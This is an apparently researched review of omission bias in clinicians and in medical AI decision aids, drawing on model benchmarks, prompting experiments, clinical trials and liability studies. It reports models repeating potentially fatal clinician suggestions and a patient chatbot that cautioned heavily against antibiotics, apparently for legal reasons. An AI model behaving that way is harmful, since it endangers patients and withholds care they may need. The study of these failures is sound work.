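| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
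| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

An appendix extends the main test of eight models to Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, GLM-4.6, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3. Most of these five are fairly recent, though GPT-4o dates from 2024, and all 13 models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. In the three families with two sizes, the larger model had the lower omission bias rate.

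An omission bias rate shows a lean toward inaction only if it is higher than the action bias rate. A model answering at random would decline to act in both frames 25% of the time and act in both 25% of the time. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o acted in both frames slightly more often than they declined in both, so they were sometimes inconsistent but did not lean toward inaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did lean toward inaction, declining in both frames 17.9% of the time and acting in both 0.5% of the time.

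Acting always means answering "yes" in this test, so even a clear lean toward inaction could come from the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, rather than from omission bias. Rewording half of the questions so that "yes" meant leaving things alone would separate the two. A model could also decline to act both times on principle, because it gives weight to the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that either acting or not acting is morally better.

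The rates probably overstate how often the pattern would appear in other dilemmas. Lee and colleagues started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas and used GPT-5 to rewrite them as pairs. Another model then answered each pair as each of five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a care ethicist. They kept only the pairs on which at least two philosophers consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight main models averaged an omission bias rate of 30% on these pairs, but only about 17% on a random sample of all usable pairs.

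### Prompts that help and prompts that backfire

The main test made models answer at once, without reasoning. Lee and colleagues then tried four other prompts on the same eight models, with these average results:

| Prompt | Omission bias rate | Action bias rate | Frame-consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
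| Argue against a first answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the opposite default | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the omission bias rate in all eight models. But the action bias rate rose by about half as much as the omission bias rate fell. The two rates ended up almost equal, so the models as a group no longer leaned toward inaction, though some individual models did. After reasoning, GPT-4o-mini had rates of 27.1% for omission and 6.5% for action, while Gemma 3 27B leaned toward action, with 3.7% for omission and 23.4% for action. An aid that reasons before it answers will probably behave more like the models did after reasoning than like the models in the main test.

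Two of the prompts made omission bias worse. In one, the model gave a tentative answer, made the best case for the opposite answer and then gave a final decision. In the other, the model gave a tentative answer, judged the same situation with the default reversed and then returned to the original question. This second prompt raised the omission bias rate in every model, although one might expect it to help most because it makes the model consider the other frame.

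Lee and colleagues suggest that models tend to choose inaction when they are uncertain, and that reasoning after an answer may only justify it. The two helpful prompts let the model reason about the moral question before answering. The evidence for this explanation is limited. Lee and colleagues searched the step-by-step reasoning for appeals to moral principles in pairs that had originally shown omission bias. Such appeals appeared in 60.7% of the pairs that became consistent and 44.8% of those that didn't change, but also in 61.6% of those that switched to action bias. Reasoning about principles may therefore move a model away from inaction without making it consistent.

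The format of the prompts may also have contributed. Llama 3.1 8B's omission bias rate rose to 96.3% when it was prompted to imagine the opposite default and to 89.6% when it was prompted to state a principle, so it was answering no to almost everything. Both prompts used an unusual answer template that the other prompts did not.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, also found that a prompt can make a bias worse. They tested three 2024 models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Prompts designed to reduce bias made the models much less likely to favor whichever option came first, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on a group of judgment biases that includes status quo bias. A hospital therefore can't assume that telling an aid to avoid omission bias will help.

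Some researchers doubt that language models' answers to moral dilemmas reveal stable preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the decisions. The original study had also distributed the victims' characteristics unevenly between the labels, so a model that merely favored one label could appear to be choosing by age or fitness. With balanced cases, some models chose at random on several characteristics.

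Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments are unreliable. They were not replying to Cheung and colleagues, and they ran their main tests of wording on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that answer format can also change newer models' triage advice. The models Oh and Demberg tested stayed accurate across wordings when one option was clearly right, so format probably matters most in close decisions, such as whether to treat the suspected clot.

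### Where the tendency comes from

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. In fine-tuning, it learns how to respond to users from a smaller set of examples or ratings. If omission bias comes mainly from pretraining, choosing different clinicians to rate the model's answers may not remove it. Developers have more control if the bias comes from fine-tuning.

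Two studies suggest that fine-tuning can introduce or strengthen biases. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without it and concluded that the biases they had found probably arise when developers fine-tune models as chatbots. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found stronger biases in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers studied the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option changes the choice between the others; the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes; and belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They did not test omission bias.

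Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether fine-tuning creates biases or brings out ones left by pretraining, which a comparison before and after fine-tuning can't show. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two instruction sets that developers had originally used for them, which gave four combinations. Models should have similar biases when they share the source of those biases, whether that is the pretrained base or the instructions. They also fine-tuned each combination three times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

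The researchers measured 32 biases, including status quo bias, by comparing each model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one designed to trigger the bias. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instructions. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly items fall into groups, was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base, 0.028 by instructions and 0.014 at random. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. However, 0.104 is a low score, and the groups overlapped heavily.

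These results can be consistent with the two studies that point to fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, both base models scored close to zero on the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50, while OLMo scored −0.13 and −0.32, and its negative scores indicate the reverse of the usual human biases. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning instructions, most models still showed biases in the same direction as others built on the same base model. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out biases whose direction was largely determined by pretraining.

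It is less clear what this means for a decision aid. These base models are small and old, and the fine-tuning updated relatively few of their parameters. It also used general instructions rather than clinicians' ratings of medical advice.

None of these studies trained a model on clinicians' decisions or feedback and then measured omission bias or relational risk judgments. Researchers could use the swapping method to test whether models pick up these tendencies from clinicians. They could fine-tune one copy of a base model on ratings from doctors who are quick to treat and another on ratings from doctors who are slow to treat, then compare the two on paired frames. Without such a comparison, it is hard to attribute an aid's omission bias to clinicians, because general text could also have produced it.

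### Models that imitate physicians

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when models imitate clinicians, though the study involved no new training. It used a 2017 survey that asked 137 primary care physicians which preventive services, such as cancer screening or exercise advice, they would discuss with two patients. Each patient had either a long visit or a short one with only five minutes for prevention. Seven models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, answered the same survey as 137 imaginary physicians.

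The models ranked the services much as the physicians did, with an average correlation of 0.83. When at least 75% of physicians, or at most 25%, would probably discuss a service, the models matched them 94% of the time. The models differed from the physicians on services where physicians were more divided. In the short visits, 38% of physicians gave high priority to diet, exercise or weight, compared with only 8.8% of the simulated physicians.

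An aid that copies the most common decision could exaggerate omission bias in the same way, recommending inaction almost every time even if only a modest majority of doctors would choose it.

However, Avnat and colleagues partly asked for imitation when they told the models to act as physicians and follow the guidelines of May 2017. Failing to discuss diet is also an error of omission rather than a sign of omission bias, because dietary advice carries little risk and time is short. Imitation did not always make the models worse, as several chose services that offered more years of life, on average, than those the physicians chose.

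### What the clinician types

A doctor's opinion can influence an aid's advice even if the aid was never trained on doctors' records. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models, most at several reasoning settings, for 21 versions in total. Each version first suggested diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, then received the case again with a clinician's suggestions and an instruction to do its own analysis.

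The clinician's suggestions had a large effect despite that instruction. When the clinician was an expert, the proportion of answers that included at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models also listed the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from copying, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis.

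The researchers then removed the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of which could harm the patient. On average, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than without any clinician's input. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate at high reasoning hardly changed. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the suggestions that raters thought could kill the patient, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning.

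These figures include harmful steps that a model might have suggested anyway. After GPT-4o saw the inexperienced clinician's steps, its overlap with them rose by 34.2 percentage points, compared with at most about half a point for the Gemini 3 Pro versions. More reasoning made GPT-5 less susceptible to the wrong diagnoses but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Lopez and colleagues did not test omission bias or relational risk judgments, since their clinicians supplied diagnoses and next steps, not feelings about a patient. But if a model adopts a doctor's wrong diagnosis, it might also adopt her reluctance to prescribe a blood thinner to a patient she has known for years. That reluctance could be harder for the model to assess than a diagnosis, because it may reflect something she has noticed about him.

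Two precautions made models repeat fewer harmful suggestions. One was to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Models then repeated an average of 5.3% of potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%. The other was to tell the model that the clinician was uncertain, which also restored much of the lost diagnostic accuracy in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Running the model repeatedly would not help much if the clinician's reluctance affected every answer the same way.

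### Errors of omission in medical advice

Medical AI systems often leave out actions they should recommend. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, with ten reworded or altered versions of each. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, by whether the benefit outweighed the harm. An AI system makes an error of commission if it recommends an inappropriate action, and an error of omission if it leaves out an appropriate one.

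The current version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources before answering. The models include GPT-5.5 and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main tests took place in May and June 2026. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of all severe errors were omissions.

A program with no preferences also makes mostly errors of omission, so this pattern doesn't show that these systems have omission bias. In the December 2025 version, Wu and colleagues included a baseline that recommended actions at random. Omissions made up 63.9% of the baseline's severe errors, because most cases call for several actions and a random selection misses many of them. The two versions differ in their scoring, so the gap between 63.9% and 80% doesn't measure omission bias either.

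The December version had another baseline, which reassured every patient and never recommended a test or treatment. Its errors were omissions almost by definition, and it had more potential for harm than any language model. In the current version, doing nothing risks severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system had a considerably lower rate, so the systems were recommending many of the actions that mattered.

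The share of errors that are omissions is also a poor measure of how readily a system acts. If an aid recommends nine of the ten things a patient needs and nothing harmful, all of its errors are omissions. Some omissions may occur because the answers were short. When the researchers asked for complete recommendations, the general-purpose models scored better, but the clinical tools scored worse.

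An error of omission in this benchmark can involve giving too much treatment, because advice to hold a drug is a recommendation that a system can fail to give. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and her next dose was two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised her doctor to hold the dose, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with precautions. A doctor who feared harming the patient would probably hold the drug. An aid would show omission bias more clearly if it left out risky treatments more often than safe ones of equal expected benefit.

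The December version shows how a developer could make an aid too reluctant to act, even without using any clinician's data. One prompt told models to give no more than five recommendations unless necessary and to "avoid harm at all costs". Another told them to maximize benefit and minimize harm. GPT-5 tended to be restrained, and prompting it to be less so made its advice safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already less restrained, and prompting it to be even less so made its advice less safe. The first prompt both limited the number of recommendations and stressed avoiding harm, so the experiment can't show which instruction mattered more.

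### When models recommend too much care

In triage, language models sometimes favor action over inaction. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang et al., 2026) compared ten physicians with five models from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. The physicians and models decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

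If seeing a clinician counts as acting, this is the opposite of what we would expect from omission bias. It fits better with the default weights that Yamin and colleagues found, which favored avoiding missed emergencies. But sending someone to a doctor is also a cautious choice for an adviser, because someone else then decides on treatment. A model could therefore recommend too many visits and still be too reluctant to recommend a risky drug.

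The comparison somewhat favors the physicians because Gourabathina and colleagues took the majority view of three physicians as the correct answer. If physicians generally send too few patients for tests, a model that correctly sends more will be marked wrong. Patients' outcomes would be a better standard.

The researchers also rewrote some of the patients' descriptions in a more emotional or more anxious tone, and changed or removed the patient's gender in others. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the tone was more emotional. A rewrite might have changed the medical facts by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, accuracy then changed as follows:

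| Physicians or model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

Choosing cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same makes physicians look stable, but it doesn't explain why some models' answers changed so much more than others'. A model's advice can depend on how a patient comes across, even though software has no attachment to the patient. None of the rewritten cases mentioned how long a doctor had known the patient, so they don't show how a model would respond to that.

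## What happens when an aid disagrees with the clinician

Suppose a corrected aid recommends heparin for the man with the suspected clot, but his doctor would rather wait. The correction can help him only if she acts on the advice. But if she does whatever the aid recommends, its mistakes will affect his treatment too.

### Good advice that physicians leave out

Wu and colleagues, who built the NOHARM benchmark of specialist consultations, also ran a randomized study in which 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. For two cases, physicians could search the internet and standard references but could not use AI. For two others they had a GPT-5.4 chat window, and for the last two they could use anything, including commercial clinical AI tools. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians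 can't explain the results.

The researchers scored the plans against the benchmark's expert ratings. Let P be the share of a plan's recommendations that experts considered appropriate, and R the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Both shares give a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one. The score is

2PR/(P + R),

which is low if either share is low.

Physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. Some barely used the AI. When physicians wrote to GPT-5.4, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. The score gap was wider between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't, but that comparison is less reliable because physicians chose whether to use it.

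In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan. Physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's answers alone.

That calculation includes GPT-5.4's bad recommendations as well as its good ones. An invented example shows how the score could still rise. Suppose 90% of what a physician recommends is appropriate, but her recommendations cover only 40% of what the patient needs. Her score is 55%. If adding all of the aid's advice lowers the appropriate share to 85% but raises coverage to 60%, her score rises to 70%. The experts rated only medical harm to the patient, so the calculation leaves out the cost of the extra tests and visits.

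A physician may leave out good advice because she skimmed the answer or disagreed with it, rather than because of omission bias. Wu and colleagues note that many omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which generalists may not see as their job, and that the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when a plan only implied it. The physicians were also writing plans that nobody would carry out, so they had little reason to fear causing a death. As with AI systems, there would be better evidence of omission bias if the physicians dropped risky treatments more often than equally valuable safe ones.

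### From advice to prescriptions

Written plans don't show whether an aid changes what patients receive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, measured this in a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese public hospital. They gave a random group of patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot could influence doctors only through what patients told them or asked for, so the experiment didn't test an aid for clinicians, but it shows how much one-sided advice to patients can affect their care.

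The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Among patients with access, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share that included a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of these patients used the chatbot, so Chen and colleagues estimate that, for those who did, prescriptions fell by about 27 points and tests rose by about 16.

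The changes occurred mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input. Doctors didn't become more cautious with patients who had no access to the chatbot, and their prescribing showed no lasting change after the experiment. These results are discouraging for developers who hope a corrected aid will teach doctors better habits, though an aid that doctors consult themselves might teach them more.

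Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the following two weeks, but they couldn't tell how many of the missing prescriptions patients had needed. They attribute the chatbot's caution to safeguards that developers add partly to limit their legal exposure. If so, an aid can be reluctant to recommend drugs for reasons unrelated to clinicians' records or ratings. Patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although some of these survey estimates were imprecise.

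### Bad advice that physicians accept

Automation bias is the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They asked 72 physicians with training in AI to assess six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three cases.

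In this randomized trial, the control group saw ChatGPT's advice alone, while the other group also saw two cues about its accuracy. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating for the recommendation in that case, shown as a number and a red, yellow or green light, and based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher in the group that saw the cues (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

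The true benefit could therefore be slight or substantial. The trial also can't show which cue helped, because the same physicians saw both. The case rating seems more likely to have helped, because benchmark accuracy is the same for every case and so gives a doctor no way to judge which recommendation to doubt.

This remedy might fail against omission bias. It relies on other models to detect the first model's errors, which they can do if their own errors are different. But most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested on paired frames favored inaction when they had to answer at once. If an aid wrongly advised against heparin and all three raters had the same bias, the doctor would see a green light. Developers would need to test the raters for omission bias before relying on them.

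### Who gets the blame

A doctor who overrides an aid also has to think about how others will judge the decision if the patient dies. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the case didn't mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share fell to 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleeding, but rose to nearly 75% if the system had found it.

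Agreeing with the AI protected the radiologist a little, while disagreeing with it hurt a lot. One reason may be that the warning removes ignorance as an excuse, and ignorance is a common excuse for harmful omissions. A doctor who waits without an aid may not have thought of a clot, but if an aid had recommended treatment, waiting looks like a decision to take the risk.

Jurors were more lenient toward the clinician when they knew that the AI made mistakes. In the version where both the clinician and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

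The order in which the radiologist read the scan and saw the AI's result also mattered. In a 2026 follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and can make bleeding much worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

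These experiments concern missed findings, while *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which the treatment itself did the harm. A woman with ovarian cancer gets worse after chemotherapy at either the standard dose or a nonstandard dose. The hospital's AI system had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. American and German laypeople and German physicians rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups their average ratings by the dose the patient received.

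| Judges | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.) Among Americans, the AI's agreement added about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Among German physicians, it made a clear difference only when the doctor gave the nonstandard dose. The German physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American malpractice cases usually go to a lay jury.

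When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally. A doctor who departs from customary practice on a corrected aid's advice may therefore be no worse off in court than one who rejects that advice. But the doctor treated the patient in every version, so the study didn't test whether people would more easily forgive a doctor for wrongly withholding treatment. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants because they failed attention checks or didn't finish the survey.

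Doctors can't count on passing the blame to the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a third of 199 mock jurors assigned some fault to an AI system. After learning that the system could not legally bear fault, they often moved that share to its user or to the victim. All ten physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about doctors relying on AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. Participants in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatric care, were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differs from an AI recommendation. But only 3 of the 20 British health professionals in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* raised the legal implications of not following an aid.

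### How advice changes anticipated regret

Blame from others can push a doctor's regret in the same direction, though it is only part of what she expects to feel. If she expects to regret a missed case (R_o = 3) three times as much as a needless treatment (R_c = 1), her regret-based threshold for treatment is R_c/(R_o + R_c), or 25%.

Suppose, for illustration, that overriding an aid doubles her regret over a bad outcome and following it halves her regret. If the aid recommends heparin, R_o becomes 6 and R_c becomes 0.5, so her threshold drops to about 8%. If it recommends waiting, R_o becomes 1.5 and R_c becomes 2, so her threshold rises to about 57%. At a 15% risk of a clot, she would wait on her own but treat if the aid recommended heparin. At 40%, she would treat on her own but wait if the aid recommended waiting.

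The fear of regretting having ignored an aid is enough to make a doctor follow it, even if she doesn't believe it. Regret thus makes an accurate aid more effective, but it also makes an inaccurate one more dangerous. An aid that raises many false alarms could lead a cautious doctor to overtreat.

The doctor's colleagues probably affect the size of these changes. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that people felt more regret when they had gone against the norm, and more when they had used AI than when they had relied on human advice. A doctor might therefore feel more regret after overriding an aid if everyone in her department follows it, or after following it if nobody else does. The experiment was not specifically about doctors, and it found no significant difference between pro-AI norms that came from colleagues and those that came from superiors.

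Stricter liability wouldn't necessarily make doctors more reluctant to use an aid. In the theoretical model of *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they worry about being sued. When liability is high they may use it too much, because the developer then has a stronger incentive to make the aid accurate.

### Changing the default

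Suppose a hospital is satisfied that its aid is right to recommend heparin more often than its doctors prescribe it. It could have the software prepare the order, so that the patient would get heparin if the doctor did nothing, and the doctor would have to cancel the order to withhold it.

Defaults affect medical choices. *Neonatology in Austria* cites an experiment in which laypeople considered a hypothetical baby born in the 23rd week of pregnancy. The default was resuscitation for some participants and comfort care for others, and people tended to follow whichever default they were given. Aberegg's survey of lung specialists suggests that defaults affect doctors too, since they chose the worse strategy more often when it meant leaving things alone.

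A default takes almost none of the doctor's time, but it works without giving her a reason to change her mind or a chance to explain what the aid has missed. If she is busy, a heparin order may go through for a man with a bleeding ulcer that the software doesn't know about. Changed defaults are better suited to decisions that are easy to reverse and have few exceptions, such as a routine follow-up test, than to the first dose of heparin. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* cites one explanation for why people follow algorithms too readily, which is that even an ordinary recommendation can act as a default.

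### Listing what the doctor hasn't done

An aid could instead compare the doctor's plan with its own and list only the actions she left out. Wu and colleagues' combined plans suggest that such a list could prevent many errors, because the missing advice was already in the chat. But their physicians had to search for it in GPT-5.4's answers, and the study didn't test whether they would have adopted more of it from a separate list. Altinger and colleagues' trial is somewhat encouraging, because physicians who saw several alternatives to the current plan chose an alternative more often than those who saw only one.

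Every minor item on an aid's list of omissions takes the doctor time to read. If heparin comes ninth, after a leaflet on exercise, she may never reach it. The aid could put the most harmful omissions first and leave out trivial ones. It should also list drugs to stop and tests to cancel, or it will correct omissions by encouraging overtreatment. The doctor could accept things she doesn't think the patient needs because ignoring an item might count against her in court.

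### Imagining the reverse default

A quicker way to expose omission bias is to ask the doctor whether she would stop the drip if it were already running. If she would, she apparently thinks the drug is too risky for this man. If she would let it run, her objection is to starting it, and she may want to reconsider.

This works only if the two situations match medically. A man who has tolerated heparin for two days has given some evidence that he won't bleed, so the clinician could reasonably continue his drug and still refuse to start it in someone else. The question should therefore describe a heparin drip that a colleague started a minute ago.

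None of the physician trials described here tested such a prompt, and results from language models suggest it could backfire. When Lee and colleagues had models give a tentative answer and then imagine the opposite default, omission bias increased in every model. Doctors may respond differently, but it would be sensible to ask them before they commit to a plan. The question takes only a few seconds, though some doctors will resent it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of ophthalmologists who disliked bias-reduction steps in a decision aid, such as requests to justify their decisions, because they added work.

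### Stating the disagreement

The aid could also show the doctor its estimated 15% risk of a clot, the 9% threshold above which treatment is worthwhile, and its resulting recommendation to treat rather than wait as she plans. She can then challenge either number.

Mastrianni and colleagues' own experiment tested AI recommendations under time pressure. They asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Providers had no AI support in some cases, an AI summary of the patient's information in others, and the summary plus a recommendation in the rest. They were more likely to decide correctly with both than with no support, even though the recommendation was occasionally wrong. The summary alone brought no clear improvement over no support. But adding the recommendation was not clearly better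 than giving the summary alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendation made the difference.

Neither kind of support slowed the providers down. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many had already formed a view. Some liked using it as a check, but others thought it lacked nuance or might bias them. Some providers could therefore lose trust in an aid that flags its disagreement with them.

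Having doctors make a decision before they see an AI's advice may make it legally safer for them to disagree with it, but may also make them more likely to disagree when they are wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues report that people who must make a provisional decision first accept less of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, and find the system less useful. This protects patients from bad advice but also makes good corrections less effective. Mock jurors, however, judged a radiologist much less harshly if she had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice will take longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something.

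In an emergency there may be no time for two separate assessments. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice first. For the suspected clot, the doctor might have a few minutes to form her own view, and a colleague could then help her. *It's still 100% on me* (2026) suggests showing contact details for a trusted human source beside an AI's output. A pharmacist or clot specialist could tell her whether her worry about a bleed is justified, which she might not be able to judge from a second number on the screen.

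The doctor could also record why she disagreed. Two of the British health professionals thought AI tools could help clinicians legally by better documenting the reasons for a decision. But one of the ten physicians interviewed about legal concerns feared that recording whether they had accepted or rejected the advice could affect their liability. Unlike "not comfortable", a note that reads "ulcer, bled last month" would probably help the doctor in court, and would give the hospital a fact that the aid had lacked.

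## How to tell a bias from a value and test an aid for it

Suppose a doctor declines to start heparin and records her reason as "not comfortable". She may have noticed something about the man that his chart omits, or she may hold a considered view about the harm a doctor may cause. She may also be thinking of a patient who bled to death last month. An aid trained on her decision can't separate these reasons, but a hospital can go some way toward it with five questions:

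1. Does she favor the same treatment when the default is reversed?
2. Do her decisions predict what happens to patients, after allowing for the risks in the record?
3. Does the patient share her preference when she explains it to him?
4. Does she still endorse it after thinking it over?
5. Would she apply it to any similar patient?

### Reversing the default

A doctor who wouldn't start a heparin drip, but would leave one running if a colleague had started it a minute ago, is basing the decision on the default. Lee and colleagues give a similar example for AI. A model might advise going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advise against scheduling the same operation for the same patient.

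Hospitals can use reversal to test a policy as well as a single decision. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes the "Reversal Test" that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed for status quo bias. Under this test, people who think it would be bad either to raise or to lower human intelligence need some reason to believe that the present level is the best one. Similarly, if doctors object to lowering a treatment threshold from 25% to 20%, the hospital can ask whether they would prefer 30%. If not, they should be able to explain why 25% is better than both. *Biases in bioethics* mentions a similar test for progress bias, so reversal isn't only useful against people who resist change.

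A doctor can pass this test and still give extra weight to harm from treatment. If she would refuse to start the drip and would also stop one already running, she is consistent, but she may be counting each death from bleeding as three in both cases. Baron and Ritov found that people cared more about whether harm was direct than about whether someone acted, and reversing the default doesn't detect an aversion to causing harm directly.

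### Checking decisions against outcomes

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with statistical formulas, discussed facts a clinician might know that a formula leaves out. In his example, a formula may give a man a high chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will put the chance near zero. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) explains that such exceptional facts may be missing from the data behind the formula. A doctor's hesitation about heparin could reflect a similar fact about the patient.

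In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such knowledge and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts such as blood pressure and hemoglobin, but not whether the patient takes anticoagulants, which a doctor can ask.

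The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine facts. In 44 informative pairs, doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of these pairs. If their decisions had reflected no information beyond the score, they would have admitted that patient in about 22.

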